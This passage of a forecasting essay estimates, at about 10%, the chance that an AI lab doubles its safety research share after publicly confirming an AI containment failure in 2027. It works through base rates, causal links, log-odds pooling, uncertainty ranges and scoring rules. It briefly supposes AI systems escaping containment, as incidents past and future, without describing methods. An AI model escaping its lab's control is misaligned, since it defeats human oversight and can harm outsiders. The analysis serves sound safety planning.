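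### Step 2: splitting by kind of incident

The 12% mixes very different events. To separate them, the forecaster estimates how common each kind of incident is among warning shots, and how likely a large reallocation is after each kind. P(R|W) is then the weighted sum:

P(R|W) = Σ P(kind|W) × P(R|kind)

The question opens when a lab first confirms a failure in 2027, so that failure is more likely to be minor. A lab with several small escapes and one serious break-in will probably confirm a small one first. The shares below are judgements loosely based on what labs disclosed in 2026. They exclude laboratory demonstrations, which do not open the question.

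| Kind of failure | Share of first failures | Chance of a large reallocation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss that harms no outsider | 70% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| Limited harm to outsiders | 28% | 12% | 3.4 points |
| Mass harm | 2% | 40% | 0.8 points |
| All | 100% | | 7.7% |

The 12% for limited harm comes from step 1, whose mix of famous disasters and forgotten accidents resembles this category more than the other two. The 5% for a near miss is lower because people often treat near misses as successes, as the experiments with NASA staff showed. The 40% for mass harm is a guess. Mass harm would put enormous pressure on a lab, but regulators might close the lab, or it might spend everything on controls.

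A weighted average is the right formula here because each incident belongs to only one of the three kinds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) tested formulas for combining two probabilities in simulations with known answers. Weighted averages were exact when the probabilities described alternative cases and each was weighted by the chance of its case.

The total of 7.7% combines very different probabilities, such as 5% for a near miss and 40% for mass harm. If mass harm made up 10% of first failures instead of 2%, and the share of near misses fell by the same 8 percentage points, the total would rise to 10.5% even if labs were no more responsive to any kind of incident.

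### Step 3: an estimate from the links

The second estimate starts from the chain between incident and budget. The question opens only when a lab confirms a failure in public, so the first two links have already held. These are judgements about the other four, each conditional on the earlier links having held:

- Link 3, people trace the failure to the AI's behaviour and the lab's training: 0.8.
- Link 4, leaders conclude that their safety research is inadequate: 0.5.
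- Link 5, they move enough into research to double the safety share: 0.4.
- Link 6, the change lasts: 0.6.

The product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6%. The third or fourth link fails in the other 60% of cases, but the share might still double and stay there, for example because a regulator demands it or the lab had already approved a plan. A 5% chance of that adds 3 percentage points, bringing the total to 12.6%.

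The fifth link is the hardest to judge. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". A lab will therefore accept large costs and delays after a failure, but OpenAI accepted them for security, not safety research. Other industries also spent mostly on operations, so the estimate of 0.4 may be too high.

#### Using the 2026 response once

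OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is mainly evidence about the third and fourth links. Before that summer, the same forecaster might have put them at 0.6 and 0.35, giving a link estimate of 9.0% instead of 12.6%. The increase is moderate because OpenAI was partly responding to concerns about its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had similar failures, was still insisting days before OpenAI's announcement that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down.

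The case is unresolved, so it can't count as a success or a failure in the beta calculation. It shouldn't count as a partial success either, because the link estimate already includes it.

#### Averaging the log odds

The two estimates are now 7.7% and 12.6%. The odds of an event are *p*/(1−*p*), so these are odds of 0.083 and 0.144. Their natural logarithms are about −2.48 and −1.94, which average −2.21. Converting back gives odds of 0.11, or a probability of 10%.

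Log odds measure the strength of evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that if several experts start from the same probability and then see different evidence, averaging their log odds gives the probability that an expert with evidence of average strength would reach. With estimates this close together, a plain average would give almost the same answer. The choice matters more when one estimate is very low. For example, the plain average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, while averaging their log odds gives about 1.6%.

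The industrial cases set the base rate and also lowered the fifth link, so multiplying the odds of the two estimates would count those cases twice. If the estimates rested on independent evidence, averaging would understate what they jointly imply. Tammet and colleagues show that the forecaster should then multiply the odds and divide by the odds of the probability both estimates started from. That would give 1.2% if both had started from 50%, or 19% if both had started from 5%.

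Averaging can also mislead when the estimates share evidence. If a forecaster set the link probabilities by working backwards from the 12% base rate, the second estimate would add no information, and its agreement with the first would not make either more credible. Adding a third estimate based on the same cases would give those cases extra weight in the average. If one estimate already uses all the evidence behind the other, the forecaster should use the more complete estimate alone, because averaging would dilute it.

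Some statisticians recommend adjusting the average of several forecasts. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal because it does not pool the forecasters' separate information. They propose extremizing, which means moving the average further from the average rate of the event. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) instead defines extremizing as a move away from 50%, and finds that for one common type of average, a small move is more likely to help than to hurt.

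Extremizing would lower the 10% estimate if it means moving away from 50%, but raise it if it means moving away from an average rate of 5%. The case for extremizing is also weak here because one forecaster made both estimates from much the same evidence, so there is little separate information to pool.

### Step 4: stating the result

The forecast is a 10% chance of a large reallocation, given that a lab confirms a containment failure in 2027. The 90% range runs from about 1% to 28%.

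That range comes from Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10% and is weighted as ten past cases. Its ends are 1 − 0.95^(1/9) = 0.6% and 1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 28%. The weight is slightly below the 12 real cases because aircraft makers and oil companies are imperfect guides to AI labs. The range is no narrower than the one for the base rate alone because the link estimate added arguments but no completed cases.

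At least three labs reported failures of this kind in 2026, so the chance that a lab confirms another in 2027 is perhaps 95%. With a 10% chance that such a failure leads to a large reallocation, the probability of both is 9.5%. A stricter forecast also requires a second lab to double its share. If that happens in a fifth of the cases where the first lab does so, the probability is about 2%. Anthropic's refusal to slow down alongside OpenAI is one reason not to go higher.

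#### The assumptions that move it most

This table changes one input at a time and gives the combined result, which starts at 10%.

| Input | Basis | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance after a near miss (5%) | Judgement, with some support from experiments | 2% gives 8% | 10% gives 12% |
| Link 5 (0.4) | Judgement | 0.2 gives 8% | 0.6 gives 12% |
| Chance of a reallocation if link 3 or 4 fails (5%) | Judgement | 1% gives 9% | 15% gives 12% |
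| Share of mass harm (2%) | Judgement, loosely based on 2026 disclosures | 0% gives 9% | 10% gives 11% |
| Forgotten incidents (24, with one doubling) | Invented | | No forgotten incidents gives 11% |

No single change moves the result by more than about two percentage points, partly because each affects only one of the two estimates. But someone who doubts that labs respond will probably lower several inputs at once. Using all three lower values in the first three rows gives 5%, and using all three higher values gives 16%. The stated range is even wider because the list of links or the choice of past cases could be a poor guide.

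#### Updates fixed in advance

A forecaster would do better to write down now how much each possible development would change the probability, because someone who waits for the news before deciding what it means can explain away almost anything.

OpenAI's 2026 case should resolve between late 2027 and the autumn of 2028. The current forecast already reflects the company's early response, so the forecaster returns links 3 and 4 to their earlier values before adding the case, to avoid counting that response twice. This lowers the combined estimate from 10% to 8.3%, or 0.83 successes in ten cases. Adding the case then gives 1.83/11, or 16.6%, if it resolves yes and 0.83/11, or 7.5%, if it resolves no.

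A forecaster who expects news to raise an estimate should raise it now, so the expected estimate after the news should roughly equal the current one. OpenAI's case has about a 20% chance of a yes, because the third link held there and the fourth probably did. The estimate would be 16.6% after a yes and 7.5% after a no, so the expected estimate is 0.2 × 16.6% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 9.3%, close enough to the present 10%.

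For other observations, the forecaster compares how often they would appear before a yes and before a no. Suppose a lab announces within three months that it will hold back a training run until researchers solve a named alignment problem. If 45% of the cases that end in a yes include such an announcement, but only 15% of those that end in a no, the announcement triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, raising the probability from 10% to 25%. The forecaster must also count the absence of an announcement, which lowers the probability from 10% to 7%.

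| Observation | New estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| The 2027 failure turns out to be a near miss | 6% |
| It does limited harm to outsiders | 15% |
| It does mass harm | 47% |
| OpenAI's 2026 case resolves yes | 17% |
| OpenAI's 2026 case resolves no | 8% |
| The lab holds back training until researchers solve a named alignment problem | 25% |
| The lab makes no such announcement within three months | 7% |
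| Two quarters after the incident, audited figures put the safety share at 1.5 times the baseline or more | 57% |
| Audited figures put it below that | 4% |

The first three rows keep the ratios between the odds in step 2. The last two rows assume that 60% of yes cases and 5% of no cases would pass the 1.5 mark by then. A forecaster can't apply every row in turn, because some observations overlap. A lab that holds back training for alignment reasons is also more likely to have a rising safety share, so after the audited figures arrive, the earlier announcement adds little information.

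If labs agreed to slow down, we would need a new forecast rather than an adjustment to this one. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its published measures, including how it divides its compute, to change if labs coordinated on the pace of development. Such an agreement could affect the share of resources labs give to safety far more than any incident.

### What the range means

A forecast of "10%, with a range of 1% to 28%" still gives a single probability, 10%. Ronald Howard's *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988) describes a definitive number that a person would adopt as their probability if they knew it. Here, that number could be the long-run share of similar incidents that lead to a large reallocation. The range describes the forecaster's uncertainty about that number, and 10% is the mean of the values it might take, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is.

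Pricing a single yes-or-no bet requires only the mean. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the lab makes a large reallocation, and the definitive number is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. The ticket is worth $2 in one case and $18 in the other, for an average of $10, the same as if everyone knew the number was exactly 10%. Howard stresses that the right figure is the mean, not the median. The median of Beta(1, 9) is only 7%, so someone who used it would sell the ticket too cheaply.

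The range starts to matter with a second incident. If the rate were known to be 10%, and two labs' responses were otherwise independent, the chance that both made large reallocations would be 1%. Under Beta(1, 9) it is (1/10) × (2/11), or 1.8%, because a large reallocation by the first lab raises the estimate for the second from 1/10 to 2/11. Howard makes the same point about nuclear power. If one plant fails in a group that everyone thought safe, the probability that the others will fail can rise substantially.

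The range also shows how far new evidence could move the forecast, though the movement depends on what evidence is likely to arrive. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate three things that people mean by confidence in a probability:

- **Reliability of the evidence.** This is how little the estimate depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. For this forecast it is low, because most inputs are judgement.
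- **Range of reasonable opinion.** Informed people could defend anything from about 1% to 28%.
- **Responsiveness to new information.** This is how much the analyst expects further work to change the estimate. Audited figures after a new incident could move it a long way, but another month of reading about Boeing probably would not.

Their example is the search for Osama bin Laden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. In the autumn of 2010, President Obama asked for more information before deciding. By the following spring, officials still disagreed and could not confirm who lived there. Obama saw no reason to wait any longer, because they had run out of practical ways to learn more.

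Someone planning around a warning shot can use the same distinction. A funder who loses little by postponing a decision might wait for OpenAI's result or for audited figures. A lab employee who wants a research plan ready before the next incident has no reason to wait, because preparing the plan takes little work and the incident may come before that evidence.

### Objections to ranges

A range around a probability can show how much new evidence should change it, which a single number can't. Some people object that a probability already expresses uncertainty about whether something will happen, so a range expresses the same uncertainty twice. But two people can both say 50% and still react differently to the same evidence. Suppose one has a coin that a laboratory has tested thousands of times, and the other has a bent coin that nobody has tossed. After eight heads in ten tosses, the first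 person should still say about 50%, and the second should say more.

*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* objects, more practically, that describing uncertainty about probabilities often has no value because it does not change anyone's decision. This is often right. Suppose a funder can spend $3 million on preparations that will produce research worth $20 million if a large reallocation follows the next incident. The preparations are worth the money only if the probability of that reallocation is above 15%. At 10%, their expected value is $2 million, so the funder declines.

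Waiting for OpenAI's case to resolve could change that decision. There is a 20% chance that the estimate rises to 16.6%, which would make the preparations worth $3.32 million, or $320,000 more than they cost. Waiting is therefore worth only $64,000 on average, and a year's delay could easily cost more than that. If the preparations cost $10 million, the funder would need a probability above 50%, and knowing the result of the OpenAI case would be worth nothing. A forecaster should still report the range, since doing so takes only one line and readers face different decisions, but most readers can act on the 10% estimate.

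A third complaint is that ranges protect forecasters from ever being wrong. If the range is 1% to 28%, neither a yes nor a no looks like much of a mistake, so only the point estimate should be scored. The range still constrains the forecaster because it implies how much each new case should move the estimate. Someone who gives a 10% estimate the weight of ten cases and then moves to 50% after a single yes has contradicted the original forecast.

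Readers may also misuse the range by quoting whichever end suits them. A lab's critics could say the chance of a serious response may be as low as 1%, and its defenders could say it may be as high as 28%. Dropping the range would prevent this but would make a guess look like a measurement. Replacing the number with a word would be worse, because a word such as "unlikely" could mean 5% to one reader and 30% to another.

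There is some evidence that people can use this information sensibly. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals descriptions of decisions such as a hostage rescue, and varied the probability and each kind of confidence separately. All three kinds of confidence influenced their judgments of the decisions. In a second experiment, people without special training could also distinguish the three kinds when making political forecasts. These were survey answers, so they do not show how people would behave with a real decision and a deadline.

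### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a yes counting as 1 and a no as 0. A lower score is better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the answer is yes and 0.1² = 0.01 if it is no.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1−*p*)² + (1−*q*)*p*² = *q*(1−*q*) + (*p*−*q*)².

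The forecaster controls only the second part, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference as an example of an improper rule. The expected absolute difference here is *q* + *p*(1−2*q*), so a forecaster who believes 10% would do best by reporting 0%.

Counting right and wrong answers is also a poor test, because forecasts of 1%, 10% and 40% all count as predicting "no" and so get the same score. Tammet and colleagues show that several of their formulas always give probabilities on the same side of 50%, even when those probabilities differ widely.

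The logarithmic score, the other common choice, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. It penalizes extreme mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who said 0% would receive an infinitely bad score if the answer turned out to be yes, while the worst possible Brier score is 1. That is an advantage for a question where many people might be tempted to say "never".

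#### When no warning shot happens

If no lab confirms a containment failure in 2027, the forecast is void and receives no score. This does not distort the incentives, because the expected score is the Brier expression multiplied by P(W), and reporting *q* still minimises it however likely the warning shot was. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) treats conditional forecasts formally, using a family of strictly proper scoring rules that includes the Brier score.

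The average Brier score should include only the questions that opened. Zero is a perfect Brier score, so counting void forecasts as 0 would let a forecaster get a perfect average by answering only questions about incidents that never happen. The forecaster should also give P(W) separately and be scored on it, so that a year without incidents still tests part of the forecast.

Voiding the forecast when no incident occurs limits what its score can test. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes observationally correct forecasts from counterfactually correct ones. A good score after real incidents supports the forecaster's P(R|W), but it provides little evidence about what the same labs would have done without an incident, so it can't confirm an estimate of the causal effect.

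#### Why one result proves little

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. One result can't show this. If labs don't reallocate resources, a forecaster who said 10% looks slightly better than one who said 20%, but that outcome was likely under either forecast (90% against 80%). Twenty cases without a reallocation would be much more informative, because that result is about ten times as likely if the true rate is 10% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%) as if it is 20% (0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%).

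Asking the main question separately about each of the five labs would provide at most five cases a year. Related questions about each incident would produce results sooner. For a containment failure in 2027, a forecaster could record these judgements:

| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Will people trace the failure to the AI's behaviour and the lab's training? | 80% |
| Will the lab hold back training until researchers solve a named alignment problem? | 18% |
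| Will the safety share rise by at least a quarter within 12 months? | 35% |
| Will it rise by at least half? | 22% |
| Will it at least double in any quarter? | 16% |
| Will it at least double and stay there for another year? | 10% |

The last four probabilities have to fall as the requirement gets harder, so the forecaster can check them for consistency. The first question tests the third link directly, and a panel could answer it within months. If people traced only two of ten failures to the lab's training, the forecaster would know well before any two-year question resolved that the 0.8 was far too high.

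These questions are not independent, so six answers about one lab provide much less evidence than six answers about six labs. If a lab's safety share doubles and stays there, the last four questions all resolve as yes. Answers about different labs are also correlated, because labs respond to the same laws and news, and to each other. Someone checking calibration should therefore group the answers by incident, and treat a good record on ten questions about one incident as closer to one success than to ten.
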